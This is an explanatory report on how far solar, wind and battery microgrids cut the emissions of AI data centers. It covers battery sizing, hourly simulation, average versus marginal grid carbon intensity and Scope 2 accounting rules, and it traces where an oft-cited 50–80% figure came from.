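# Solar, wind and battery microgrids for AI data centers: how far they cut emissions, and under what conditions

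## Microgrids and the electricity use of an AI data center

A microgrid is a local power system with its own generation, storage and controls that can run with or without the public grid. An AI data center is a building or campus of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries on or beside the site can supply some or nearly all of the data center's electricity, so it uses less power from coal and gas plants. The reduction in greenhouse gas emissions depends on the local weather, the size of the equipment, the power source used when sun and wind fall short, and the electricity supply the data center would otherwise have had. One figure in circulation is a cut of 50–80% "in favorable conditions".

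The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the world consumed that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The agency's latest outlook, the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centers will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep every pledge (Evans 2026,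 in *IEA*).

In the same outlook, emissions grow only slightly more slowly than electricity use. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) breaks down the supply by region: natural gas provides around 60% of the electricity for large U.S. data centers in 2030, coal provides nearly half of the supply to AI data centers in China, and renewables provide around 70% in the European Union. If consumption doubles while emissions rise by 70%, emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by only about 15%.

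The IEA notes that most data center operators would still rather connect to the grid. They consider on-site power mainly because the wait for a connection has become so long, so any cut in emissions is usually a by-product. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites queues of more than five years for a grid connection in some U.S. regions, and quoted waits of four to seven years for a new gas turbine. Many U.S. developers have nonetheless chosen gas turbines or engines on their own land. A site that runs on solar panels and batteries without a grid connection avoids both waits.

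### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which electricity flows, measured in megawatts (MW), and energy is the amount that flows over a period, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 100 MWh every hour, 2,400 MWh a day and 876,000 MWh (0.876 TWh) a year. A typical AI-focused data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction in 2025 would use twenty times as much, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*.

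A data center can use much less electricity than its rating in megawatts suggests. U.S. data centers had about 54,000 MW of operating capacity in 2024 and used 233 TWh, according to COMPASS's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from a research consortium at the University of Texas at Austin. That is about half of the 473 TWh they would have used running at full capacity all year.

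A power plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by its maximum output. A 100 MW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25%, a round number for illustration, averages 25 MW over a year and delivers 219,000 MWh. Producing as much energy in a year as the 100 MW data center consumes would take 400 MW of panels. A gas plant's capacity factor depends largely on how hard its owner chooses to run it. The weather caps the capacity factor of a solar or wind farm, though the owner can lower it by discarding output.

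A battery has a power rating, which is how fast it can charge or discharge, and an energy rating, which is how much it can store. Newkirk and colleagues build their simulated microgrids from blocks of 60 MW and 240 MWh, each made up of 48 container-sized units. A block can run at full power for four hours. Two blocks can deliver up to 120 MW, enough for the 100 MW data center, but they hold only 480 MWh and would be empty in under five hours. Running the data center through a 14-hour winter night takes 1,400 MWh, or six blocks, even before counting losses. Those six blocks could deliver 360 MW, far more than the data center uses. In a solar microgrid, the energy rating nearly always determines how many batteries the site needs.

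### The parts of a microgrid

Solar panels produce direct current (DC), which flows one way, and batteries store and release DC. The public grid runs on alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. Wind turbines and conventional power plants supply the grid with AC. Newkirk and colleagues model battery blocks with lithium iron phosphate cells, which are common in grid storage. They chose these cells for their durability and quick response.

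Inverters convert direct current into alternating current. Most solar farm inverters follow the voltage and frequency set by the grid. A microgrid running alone has no grid to follow, so it needs either a spinning generator or a *grid-forming* inverter to set the voltage and frequency for the site. Every conversion loses some energy, and solar power goes through several in an ordinary data center. The panels' output is converted to alternating current for distribution, then back to direct current at the server, because chips run on direct current. In a DC-coupled design, the panels charge the batteries without an inverter in between. An all-DC site has no inverters. Pilot all-DC facilities exist in the United States, Japan and Europe, and the IEA reports that AI data centers are moving towards high-voltage direct current for their internal wiring.

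The controller is the hardware and software that balances supply and load from moment to moment. A common rule is to power the computers from sun and wind first, charge the batteries with any surplus, discharge them when output falls short, and use the grid or a generator last. When the batteries are full and the site cannot export power, the controller discards the extra output, which engineers call curtailment. COMPASS distinguishes a microgrid by its local controller from generation *behind the meter*, meaning generation on the customer's side of the utility meter that the site uses before any grid power. Solar panels wired into a data center are behind the meter, but they are not a microgrid if they have to shut down whenever the grid fails.

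A site connected to the public grid also has a transformer to match voltages and switches that can disconnect it from the grid. Most designs also include backup generators that burn diesel or natural gas. A conventional data center has a separate set of batteries, the uninterruptible power supply, to provide power after a grid failure until the generators take over. In a battery microgrid, a small share of the main storage, placed close to the servers, can provide this power instead.

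How much backup a site needs depends on the uptime it demands. For a power system, uptime is the share of hours in which it serves the full load, so an hour with 90% of the power counts as a failure, just as a blackout does. The industry also uses the word for the share of time that computers are available to users, and counts it in "nines" (99.9% is three nines). A power system with 99.9% uptime may fall short for 8.8 hours a year, and one with 99.99% uptime for 53 minutes. Uptime doesn't measure emissions, so a site can meet its target with diesel generators as well as with batteries.

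### Connected, islanded or contracted

A grid-connected microgrid imports power when its own sources fall short and, where the utility allows it, may export any excess. It can also disconnect from the grid during an outage and keep running, and owners have often bought microgrids for that purpose alone. Wilden (2026), in *Microgrids must push beyond pilots, into everyday grid operations*, quotes Jackie Baum of the Electric Power Research Institute, a U.S. research body, who objects to leaving the equipment idle between emergencies: "The majority of the time, the power is on." She is concerned with what utilities could gain from using it, but her point also applies to emissions, because solar panels and batteries that powered the computers only during blackouts would avoid almost no emissions over a year.

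An islanded microgrid has no connection to the public grid, or has disconnected from it. A site may island itself for an hour during a storm or for its whole life. A permanently islanded site has to supply all its own electricity, even in the worst week of the year. Islanded microgrids don't have to use renewable power. One of the islanded designs that Newkirk and colleagues compare runs entirely on natural gas with diesel backup, and many of the on-site power projects now under way in the United States burn gas. The IEA finds that reliable on-site gas supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand.

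A power purchase agreement differs from a microgrid, though company announcements can make the two sound similar. Under such an agreement, the data center's owner agrees to buy the output of a wind or solar farm that feeds the public grid, perhaps hundreds of kilometers away. The data center still draws its power from its local grid. On a windless night it runs on whatever plants are operating nearby, even if the contracted farm produces as much energy over the year as the data center consumes. The contract may well have helped to get the farm built, which can lower emissions somewhere. But it adds nothing to *renewable coverage*, the share of a data center's yearly electricity use that its own solar, wind and batteries supply. Renewable coverage can be zero even when a company has contracts for 100% of its consumption.

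### What the load looks like

A data center uses electricity for its computing equipment and for supporting systems, mostly cooling. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by that of the computing equipment. Modern data centers typically have a PUE between 1.1 and 1.8, according to IIR's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*, so cooling and other overheads add 10% to 80% to the computing equipment's energy use. Climate accounts for part of this range. In a cold region, outside air does much of the cooling, while a hot, humid site needs chillers that use a lot of power, especially on summer afternoons.

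Newkirk and colleagues model a facility made up of nodes, each a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips that draws 7.3 kilowatts on average and 8.5 at most. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 nodes, so the computing alone averages about 91 MW and peaks at 106 MW. Adding cooling for nearly the hottest hours of the year and a 5% margin brings the design load to roughly 131 MW. With a PUE of 1.1, average use would be about 100 MW, so the steady 100 MW data center in the earlier examples is roughly this size. Fuel use and emissions depend on average use, but wires and inverters have to be sized for the peak.

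During training, a model learns from a very large body of data. Training the biggest models can take months without a break, with each node drawing on average 70–80% of its rated maximum. The load is steady from hour to hour and day to day, apart from the effect of weather on cooling, but it swings sharply within a second because the chips all compute at the same time and then all exchange results. Newkirk and colleagues describe swings of thousands of watts per node within milliseconds. A simultaneous swing of 2 kW at each of 12,500 nodes adds up to 25 MW. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of rated capacity within a second.

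Swings of this kind can disturb the voltage for other nodes in the building and, through the grid, for nearby hospitals and homes. An islanded site has no large network to soften them, so the microgrid's own batteries and power electronics have to absorb them all. This requires a fast response and a high enough power rating, but little stored energy. Supplying an extra 50 MW for one second takes about 14 kilowatt-hours, a small fraction of what any of the container-sized battery units can hold. In their main AC design, Newkirk and colleagues assume that small battery units with grid-forming inverters beside the data halls can hold the voltage steady without passing all of the computers' power through extra conversion equipment. They also calculate what that equipment would cost if the assumption fails. The swings hardly matter for emissions because they average out well within an hour, so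 a simulation with hourly steps can treat the training load as nearly constant.

Electricity use for inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, depends on when people are awake and when automated systems send requests. A site that serves mainly local users may draw more power by day than by night, which would suit solar panels a little better than a flat load does. It is unclear how much of the future load will follow this pattern. COMPASS cites a projection in which large-scale training takes nearly 80% of AI's electricity in 2030. But the IEA reports that major providers' active users tripled within a year, and that newer uses such as video generation and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. Both trends increase the electricity used for inference, so the 80% projection looks uncertain.

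### Why a flat load is hard to match

Over a year, the 400 MW of panels at the 100 MW data center produce as much electricity as the computers use. The computers draw 100 MW around the clock, while the panels' output ranges from close to 400 MW on a clear day at noon to zero at midnight. Six of the 240 MWh battery blocks can store enough of the surplus to run the computers through a long night. A week of heavy cloud that halves the panels' average output leaves the site 8,400 MWh short. Covering that shortfall would take 35 blocks, most of which would sit unused for the rest of the year. The owner could instead double the number of panels to cover the load even in the cloudy week, but would then discard much of the output in every sunny week. Wind turbines help where the wind blows at night or in winter, though some weeks are both dark and calm. A business that closes in the evening would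 avoid part of this problem, but a training run that lasts for months needs as much power at night as at noon.

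## Operational emissions and what counts as a cut

Operational emissions are the greenhouse gases released in generating the electricity a data center runs on. With a microgrid, nearly all of them occur when the site has to draw on the grid or a generator. Emissions from making the panels, turbines and batteries are separate and are called embodied emissions.

### Coverage and the size of the cut

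Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity (g/kWh). A year's operational emissions are the electricity used in each hour times the carbon intensity of the supply in that hour, added up over all 8,760 hours:

*operational emissions = sum over all hours of (electricity used × carbon intensity)*

Electricity from the site's own solar panels and wind turbines counts as zero in this sum. Grid power has the intensity of the plants that feed the grid. The intensity of an on-site generator depends on its fuel and efficiency. Burning natural gas releases about 180 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a simple turbine that turns 33% of the heat into electricity emits roughly 550 g/kWh of electricity. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, can convert about 47% of the heat and then emits around 380 g/kWh.

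Multiplying a year's total consumption by the year's average carbon intensity is simpler but can mislead. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses annual averages and acknowledges that they don't capture how cooling raises demand in hot hours, when the grid may be cleaner or dirtier than usual. The problem is larger with a microgrid, because the site needs outside power mostly at night and in bad weather.

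A short formula gives the percentage cut. Suppose the data center uses *L* kilowatt-hours a year. Without the microgrid, all of it comes from the baseline supply, the one the data center would otherwise have had, at an average intensity *b*. Emissions are *L × b*. With a microgrid whose renewable coverage is *c*, the grid or a generator supplies the remaining (1 − *c*) × *L* at an average intensity *r*, so emissions are (1 − *c*) × *L* × *r*. Dividing the second amount by the first removes *L*:

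*cut = 1 − (1 − c) × r ÷ b*

The cut equals the coverage only if the remaining power is as carbon-intensive as the baseline. The two may differ even when both come from the same grid, because *r* is an average over only the hours when the site needs outside power. Irion, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Microgrid Composition for Sustainable Data Centers*, simulated a small data center with an average load of 1.62 MW. In Houston, wind turbines and a battery covered 71% of its electricity but cut operational emissions by 62%. In Berkeley, California, 60% coverage gave a 50% cut. By the formula, the remaining grid power was about 1.3 times as carbon-intensive as the baseline in Houston and 1.25 times in Berkeley. This is probably because when the site has little wind or sun, nearby wind and solar farms also produce less, so the grid burns more gas.

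Both intensities also have to cover the same emissions. Some published figures cover the whole life of a plant, including its construction. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (Wiesner and Kao, 2025) cites a life-cycle figure of 48 g/kWh for large solar farms, which have no operational emissions. The gas figures above include only CO2 from the exhaust. They leave out methane leaks from wells and pipelines, so they understate gas's effect on the climate.

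### The baseline

PJM is the largest grid operator in the United States, and its territory includes Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, put PJM's average intensity at about 350 g/kWh in January 2025 and 360 in July. In spring and autumn it fell to between 270 and 300, because demand was low and nuclear and renewable plants met a larger share of it. The median intensity of individual plants in the region was 380 g/kWh for combined-cycle gas, 570 for simple gas turbines and 900 for coal. The simple turbines varied widely, with the middle 80% between 460 and 830.

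Suppose a data center in this region leaves the grid, gets 44% of its electricity from solar, wind and batteries, and burns gas at 550 g/kWh for the rest. Measured against the January grid, its emissions fall by 12% (1 − 0.56 × 550 ÷ 350). If the developer would otherwise have run the whole site on the same gas turbines, the cut is 44%. The two figures compare the same equipment and emissions with different baselines.

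Setting the cut to zero in the formula gives the break-even coverage, *c = 1 − b ÷ r*, which is 36% for a 350 g/kWh grid and 550 g/kWh gas. Below that coverage, a site that leaves the grid for renewables and gas raises its emissions. The table applies both formulas to other baselines, with gas at 550 g/kWh supplying the remaining power.

| Baseline | Intensity (g/kWh) | Change in emissions at 44% coverage | Change in emissions at 80% coverage | Break-even coverage |
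|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM average, low end for spring and autumn | 270 | +14% | −59% | 51% |
| PJM average, January | 350 | −12% | −69% | 36% |
| Combined-cycle gas | 380 | −19% | −71% | 31% |
| The same gas turbines as the backup | 550 | −44% | −80% | 0% |
| Coal | 900 | −66% | −88% | none |

There is no break-even point against coal, because gas turbines with no renewables would already emit 39% less. The choice of baseline matters less at high coverage. At 44% coverage, emissions range from 14% above the baseline to 66% below it, depending on which baseline in the table is used. At 80%, they are more than 50% below every baseline.

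The right row depends on what the developer would have done without the microgrid, which nobody can observe. Where a grid connection is available soon, the grid is the natural baseline. Where the queue is longer than five years, the developer might have installed gas turbines and kept them, or run them only until the connection came through. Five years on gas at 550 g/kWh followed by fifteen years on a grid at 350 g/kWh average 400 g/kWh, and the 44% microgrid cuts emissions by 23% compared with that average.

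Baselines also change after construction. The IEA's projections for 2030 imply that data centers' emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by about 15% worldwide. If PJM's average fell by as much, from 350 to just under 300 g/kWh, the microgrid that had cut emissions by 12% would emit about 4% more than the grid. A cut calculated from today's grid is therefore a poor guide to twenty years of operation, unless the site can also reduce its gas use.

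### Average and marginal intensity

The grid figures so far are averages, calculated by dividing total emissions from the region's power plants by the electricity they produced. Nuclear plants and wind and solar farms usually produce all they can regardless of demand, so a gas or coal plant has to increase its output to serve a new data center. The marginal intensity is the rise in emissions per additional kilowatt-hour. Shi and Yan calculate that an extra 100 MW on the PJM grid caused emissions of about 650 g/kWh in January 2025 and 690 g/kWh in July, nearly twice the average.

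*Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Cote and Sun, 2025) reports a wider gap in a simulation of the western U.S. grid, where the average intensity was 202 g/kWh and the marginal intensity was 672 g/kWh. The marginal intensity was about 90 g/kWh in the Pacific Northwest and Montana, where hydropower often meets additional demand, and about 710 g/kWh across Idaho, Wyoming, Colorado and Utah, which have a lot of coal power.

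The choice between average and marginal grid intensity can greatly change the result for a microgrid that leaves the grid and burns gas. The 44% microgrid cuts emissions by 12% against the average baseline of 350 g/kWh and by 53% against a marginal baseline of 650. Even a data center run entirely on 550 g/kWh gas would show a 15% cut against the marginal baseline. For a microgrid that stays connected, the percentage changes less, because the marginal intensity applies to both the baseline and the remaining power, but the tonnage still changes. If the remaining power has the same intensity as the baseline, 60% coverage at a 100 MW data center avoids about 184,000 metric tons of CO2 a year at 350 g/kWh and about 342,000 at 650.

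The argument for the marginal measure is that it captures the emissions a decision causes. *Retail electricity costs and emissions incentives are misaligned* (2025) recommends average intensities for existing loads that cannot adjust their use, and marginal intensities for decisions that change demand, including where to put a new load. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) takes the same position on moving computing work between regions or hours. It notes that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for corporate emissions accounting, also calls for marginal rates when an intervention changes electricity use. In Cote and Sun's simulation, marginal intensity predicted the effects of siting data centers, shifting their work and adding renewable plants with over 85% accuracy.

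Wiesner and Kao reject the marginal measure both for accounting and for deciding when to use power, mainly because nobody can measure marginal emissions. Average intensity can be calculated directly from public generation data, but identifying the plant that responded to a small change in demand requires a model of markets and transmission limits, and different models can give very different results. They quote WattTime, a major provider of marginal estimates, conceding that these emissions "are not directly measurable". Electricity Maps, another provider, has stopped supporting the measure.

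Wiesner and Kao's second objection is that the marginal figure can discourage consumers from using surplus power. On a grid with solar, flexible gas and a coal plant that needs hours to change its output, the coal plant may produce more than customers need before dawn. A consumer could use that surplus without any extra fuel being burned, yet the marginal figure would still be high. The figure also doesn't show how much power a consumer can take before another plant has to start. Wiesner and Kao would rather have grid operators publish the amount of surplus power directly. They accept, though, that averages hide how a grid works and that some kind of marginal measure is clearly needed.

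A single plant may not be able to supply a large new load, so an estimate based on one plant's emission rate can be wrong. In Shi and Yan's model of PJM, the next kilowatt-hour at 9 a.m. on January 20, 2025, came from a coal unit emitting 960 g/kWh. A 100 MW increase used that unit's last 47.5 MW and took the rest from a gas plant emitting 400 g/kWh, so the average for the increase was about 660 g/kWh. Over the year, the single-plant estimate for a 100 MW increase was off by more than 10% in 15–21% of hours, depending on the month. For a 1,000 MW increase, it was off by more than 10% in 60–83% of hours in every month except July.

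Most of these faults matter more for hour-by-hour scheduling than for assessing a microgrid, which changes demand on the grid for decades. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel over a year. Shi and Yan report a test in which Cote and Sun added a 200 MW load to a simulated grid a thousand times, at random places and hours. The total rise in emissions was 14% larger than predicted from the marginal figures.

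The overall level of marginal emissions intensity remains uncertain. Shi and Yan's model, which ignores transmission limits, has coal as the marginal fuel in 45–49% of hours in January and July, but PJM's published data for a data center hub in Virginia show it there only 21–28% of the time. Applying typical plant intensities to PJM's data suggests a marginal intensity closer to 500 or 550 g/kWh than to 650. At 500 g/kWh, the gas-backed microgrid would cut emissions by 38% instead of 53%. Each kWh of solar may also avoid less than the average marginal emissions, because marginal intensity in the sunnier regions of Cote and Sun's simulation dips when solar output is high.

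Over time, added demand changes which power plants exist. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) separates the short run, when existing gas or coal plants serve a new data center, from the long run, when utilities respond to growing demand by building plants and lines or postponing retirements. A short-run marginal figure fits the first few years best. In later years, the cut in emissions depends on whether the utility would have built a gas plant or a wind farm to serve the data center, which hourly figures don't show.

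### Company reports and certificates

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol divides a company's emissions into scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from equipment the company owns or controls, such as a gas turbine. Scope 2 covers indirect emissions from the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys. A data center that leaves the grid for solar panels and its own gas turbines moves its remaining electricity emissions from Scope 2 to Scope 1. In the example with 44% coverage, the company could truthfully report a 100% cut in Scope 2, although its total operational emissions fell by only 12%. If another firm owns the turbines and sells the power to the data center, those emissions stay in the data center's Scope 2.

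Companies have to calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, as GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. The location-based method uses the average emissions intensity of the grids where a company operates. The market-based method uses the emissions intensity of the electricity it has contracted to buy.

Because the location-based method uses average emissions, it assigns a new load much lower emissions than the load causes. Shi and Yan estimate that a constant extra 100 MW of data center demand throughout January 2025 caused 48,250 metric tons of CO2 on the PJM grid, but that the method assigned the data center only 25,780 tons. The rest slightly raised the regional average, so every other customer reported slightly higher emissions.

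The market-based method depends on renewable energy certificates. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour generated by a renewable plant, and the plant's owner can sell it separately from the electricity. Under annual matching, a company compares a year's certificates with a year's consumption. The 100 MW data center could buy 876,000 certificates from a distant solar farm and report zero market-based emissions, while its location-based emissions on a 350 g/kWh grid would be about 307,000 tons.

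Under hourly matching, a certificate would count only against electricity used in the same hour that the plant generated the power. If the solar farm met or exceeded the data center's demand for ten hours a day and produced nothing in the other fourteen, hourly matching would recognize 42% of the consumption instead of 100%. A microgrid without batteries has the same limit because it can use power only as it is generated. Even hourly certificates don't prove a cut in emissions, because they may come from a wind farm that has operated for years and would have produced the same power without the purchase.

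Some companies already track their clean energy by the hour, including Google, which uses time-stamped certificates (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*). The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, but the matching itself is optional for now (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). Amazon's emissions rose even though it matched its global energy use with clean power (Holder, 2026, *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*). The increase doesn't by itself discredit the matching, since a company's total can also include emissions from construction and transport.

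### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

The current Scope 2 guidance dates from 2015. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol consulted on a revision that would require large organizations to match certificates to their electricity use by the hour. The certificates would also have to come from plants that could plausibly deliver power to the place of use. Smaller organizations could keep matching annually, and a legacy clause would protect existing long-term contracts.

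Two less prominent proposals would affect how a microgrid's owner reports the power it still buys from the grid. The first would require companies using the location-based method to choose the free, public emissions intensity figures that are most precise by place and time. Where those figures are hourly, a site that buys mostly on windless nights could no longer apply the grid's yearly average to those purchases. The second, for the market-based method, would count electricity without a certificate or similar contract at the emissions intensity of the power nobody else had claimed, or of fossil plants if no such figure existed.

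Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reports that, of the 909 respondents who addressed hourly matching, 70% gave it little or no support and 22% were in favor. Support among companies was 12%, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents worried that the rule would discourage firms from buying clean energy at all and would be expensive to administer and audit. Supporters said that matching by time and place would help direct corporate money towards new clean plants, and some wanted to restrict claims to newer projects.

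In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches instead of adopting the proposal, and a technical working group was due to start that work in September. The board has also returned to consequential reporting, which estimates how a company's actions change emissions on the grid. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) covered this method separately. Under it, a company could get credit for adding batteries or financing solar farms on a coal-heavy grid, even one where it has no operations.

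The timetable is unsettled. Argus Media's summary of its article gives 2026 for a second Scope 2 consultation and 2027 for the finished standard. The article itself gives the second quarter of 2027 for consultation on a joint corporate standard with the International Organization for Standardization, and late 2028 for its publication. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, also expect the next consultation no earlier than the second quarter of 2027. As of early December 2026, companies still report under the 2015 guidance, which allows annual matching.

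### Where the 50–80% figure comes from

*The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (Patel, Mahalingam and Patel, 2025) states that microgrids with solar, wind and batteries cut operational emissions by 50–80% "in favorable conditions". It is a course paper that three Rutgers University students completed in December 2025, and it reviews published literature without simulating or measuring a microgrid. The range appears in one sentence, without a location, a baseline or a figure for the share of electricity the microgrid would supply. The only explanation given is that this share would be "a significant fraction".

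Their source for the range is Goldman Sachs' *AI to drive 165% increase in data center power demand by 2030* (2025). That article forecasts data center growth and the grid spending it will require, but contains nothing about microgrids, solar panels, wind turbines or emissions cuts. Web searches turn up no other source for the range, so no known evidence supports it.

A different Goldman Sachs article, published in January 2025 and focused on nuclear power for data centers, has similar figures. In it, an analyst says, based on conversations with renewable energy developers, that wind and solar with storage could serve "roughly 80%" of a data center's demand. The article also estimates that solar, batteries and natural gas together would emit 67% less than a combined-cycle gas plant. The students may have had these figures in mind and cited the wrong page, but the article isn't in their references.

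The 80% is a share of electricity, but the headline of IntelliNews' *Renewables could power 80% of data centres, Goldman Sachs says* (2025) presents it as a share of data centers. Goldman Sachs' two numbers are compatible, since the formula gives a 70% cut with 80% coverage, simple turbines at 570 g/kWh for the remaining power, and a baseline of combined-cycle gas at 380 g/kWh.

The unsourced figure of 50–80% cuts could still be right, but only if coverage is high. Under the formula, cuts of this size require 50–80% coverage if the remaining power is as carbon-intensive as the baseline, and 68–87% if the site leaves a 350 g/kWh grid and burns gas at 550 g/kWh for the remainder.

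The lower of those coverage ranges is enough only if the remaining power is no dirtier than the baseline. In Irion and colleagues' results, the remaining power at a grid-connected site is 25–30% dirtier than the baseline. Power from gas turbines exceeds the baseline by even more wherever the grid is reasonably clean.

A carbon-heavy baseline makes the condition easier to meet, and the same percentage cut avoids more CO2. At Cote and Sun's marginal intensities, an 80% cut at a 100 MW data center avoids about 498,000 tons of CO2 a year in the coal-heavy interior of the American West and 63,000 in the Pacific Northwest. A Northwest site that left the grid and burned gas at 550 g/kWh would need 84% coverage to break even. Choosing a favorable region can also cut carbon without a microgrid, by up to 49% according to the students' paper, which is close to the bottom of the range they give for microgrids.

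The claim also depends on the developer building the whole system. On the 350 g/kWh grid, a design with 80% coverage and gas backup would cut emissions by 69%. If the developer installs the gas turbines first and then stops adding panels and batteries at 40% coverage, the cut is 6%.

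## How much of the load sun and wind can meet, hour by hour

Renewable coverage is a yearly figure, but it depends on what happens in each hour. To calculate it, researchers simulate the year in steps of an hour or less and track how much energy the battery holds.

### The hourly balance

In each step, the simulation compares the output of the panels and turbines with the data center's demand and then follows the controller's usual order:

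1. The computers use solar and wind power directly, up to their full demand.
2. Any surplus charges the battery, as far as its power rating and remaining room allow.
3. The site exports the surplus that the battery can't take, or discards it if there is no grid connection or no buyer.
4. If output falls short of demand, the battery discharges to fill the gap, as far as its power rating and stored energy allow.
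5. The grid or a generator supplies whatever is still missing.

Adding up the fifth item over the year gives the remaining power, from which the coverage follows.

The steps have to run in sequence because the battery starts each hour with the charge it had at the end of the previous one. Five sunny days followed by two dark ones can give lower coverage than the same days in a different order, because the battery fills up on the first sunny day and has no room for the next day's surplus.

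Newkirk and colleagues use this order for their islanded solar designs, which discard any surplus the battery can't take. Those designs have no fifth step, so an hour in which the battery runs out counts against uptime. Wiesner, Behnke and colleagues (2023) describe *Vessim*, an open-source simulator for computing sites with their own power supply. By default, it exports surplus power to the public grid and imports power to cover shortfalls. In their example, a site is 300 watts short for five minutes, a shortfall of 25 watt-hours. If the battery holds only 10 watt-hours, the other 15 come from the grid.

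The default order does not depend on how clean the grid is at that moment. A site in Texas with wind turbines and a small battery might empty the battery on a calm midday, when the grid has plenty of solar power, and then have to buy power in the evening. Gas plants in Texas often produce the most between 6 and 8 p.m., according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). Saving the battery for those hours would lower emissions without changing the coverage. Vessim's users can replace the default with such a rule.

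### One sunny day

Suppose the 100 MW data center has 360 MW of solar panels with a capacity factor of 28%, and the day has ten hours of sun. The panels produce 360 × 0.28 × 24 = 2,419 MWh, slightly more than the 2,400 MWh that the computers use. Output averages 242 MW over the ten hours. The computers use 100 MW of this, or 1,000 MWh, which is 42% of the day's demand. Without a battery, the site has to export or discard the other 1,419 MWh and buy 1,400 MWh for the night.

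A 1,400 MWh battery can take the whole surplus. If 10% of the energy is lost in charging and discharging, the computers get 1,277 MWh back during the night. Together with the 1,000 MWh used directly, that covers 95% of the day's demand. The battery runs out about 75 minutes before sunrise.

The table shows how other sizes of solar farm and battery would perform on the same day.

| Panels (MW) | Battery (MWh) | Used directly (MWh) | From battery (MWh) | Exported or discarded (MWh) | Coverage |
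|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,419 | 42% |
| 360 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 641 | 71% |
| 360 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,277 | 0 | 95% |
| 360 | 2,800 | 1,000 | 1,277 | 0 | 95% |
| 380 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 0 | 100% |
| 720 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,838 | 42% |
| 720 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,283 | 100% |

Neither doubling the panels without a battery nor doubling the 1,400 MWh battery without more panels increases coverage. On this day, the cheapest way to cover the last 5% is to add 20 MW of panels, which makes up for the energy lost in the battery.

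Real solar output climbs in the morning and falls in the afternoon, so it is below 100 MW for part of the day. If output rises steadily from zero to 360 MW, stays there, and then falls at the same rate, with the same daily total, the computers can use about 910 MWh directly, and coverage without a battery drops to 38%. Coverage with the 1,400 MWh battery barely changes, because the panels produce less early and late in the day but have a larger surplus around noon, which the battery stores.

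*Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), by the energy research group Ember, gives similar proportions for an average day in Las Vegas, where 5 kW of panels and a 17 kWh battery can supply a steady 1 kW. A steady 100 MW would need 500 MW of panels and 1,700 MWh of storage. Ember assumes fixed panels, which average about 20% of their rated output. Many large solar farms do better by turning their panels to follow the sun. Ember's battery is larger than the longest night requires because operators usually avoid fully charging or draining batteries, as Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run 'close to 24/365'* (2025) explains.

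### Adding wind

Wind turbines can reduce the amount of storage a site needs if they produce more at night, as they do on average in Texas. *Asset valuation and market price forecasting*, by the U.S. energy consultancy E3, charts average output there by hour of the day. Solar peaks at about 55% of capacity around midday, while wind peaks at around 40% overnight and dips during the day.

At 40% of capacity, 150 MW of turbines would supply 60 MW through the night. The 100 MW data center would then need only 40 MW from its battery for 14 hours, or 560 MWh instead of 1,400 MWh. Charging the smaller battery would take less solar power, so about 240 MW of panels would be enough even if the turbines produced nothing by day. Panels and turbines would total 390 MW, about the same as the 380 MW of panels that gave full coverage without wind, but the battery would be 60% smaller.

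This calculation uses an average night. Turbines that average 40% of capacity may run at full power one night and stand still the next, and on a still night the smaller battery would be empty in less than six hours. The benefit also depends on location. West Texas winds are strongest at night, but Gulf Coast winds tend to peak with the afternoon sea breeze, so a coastal site's wind output overlaps more with its solar output.

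### A simulated year in Houston and Berkeley

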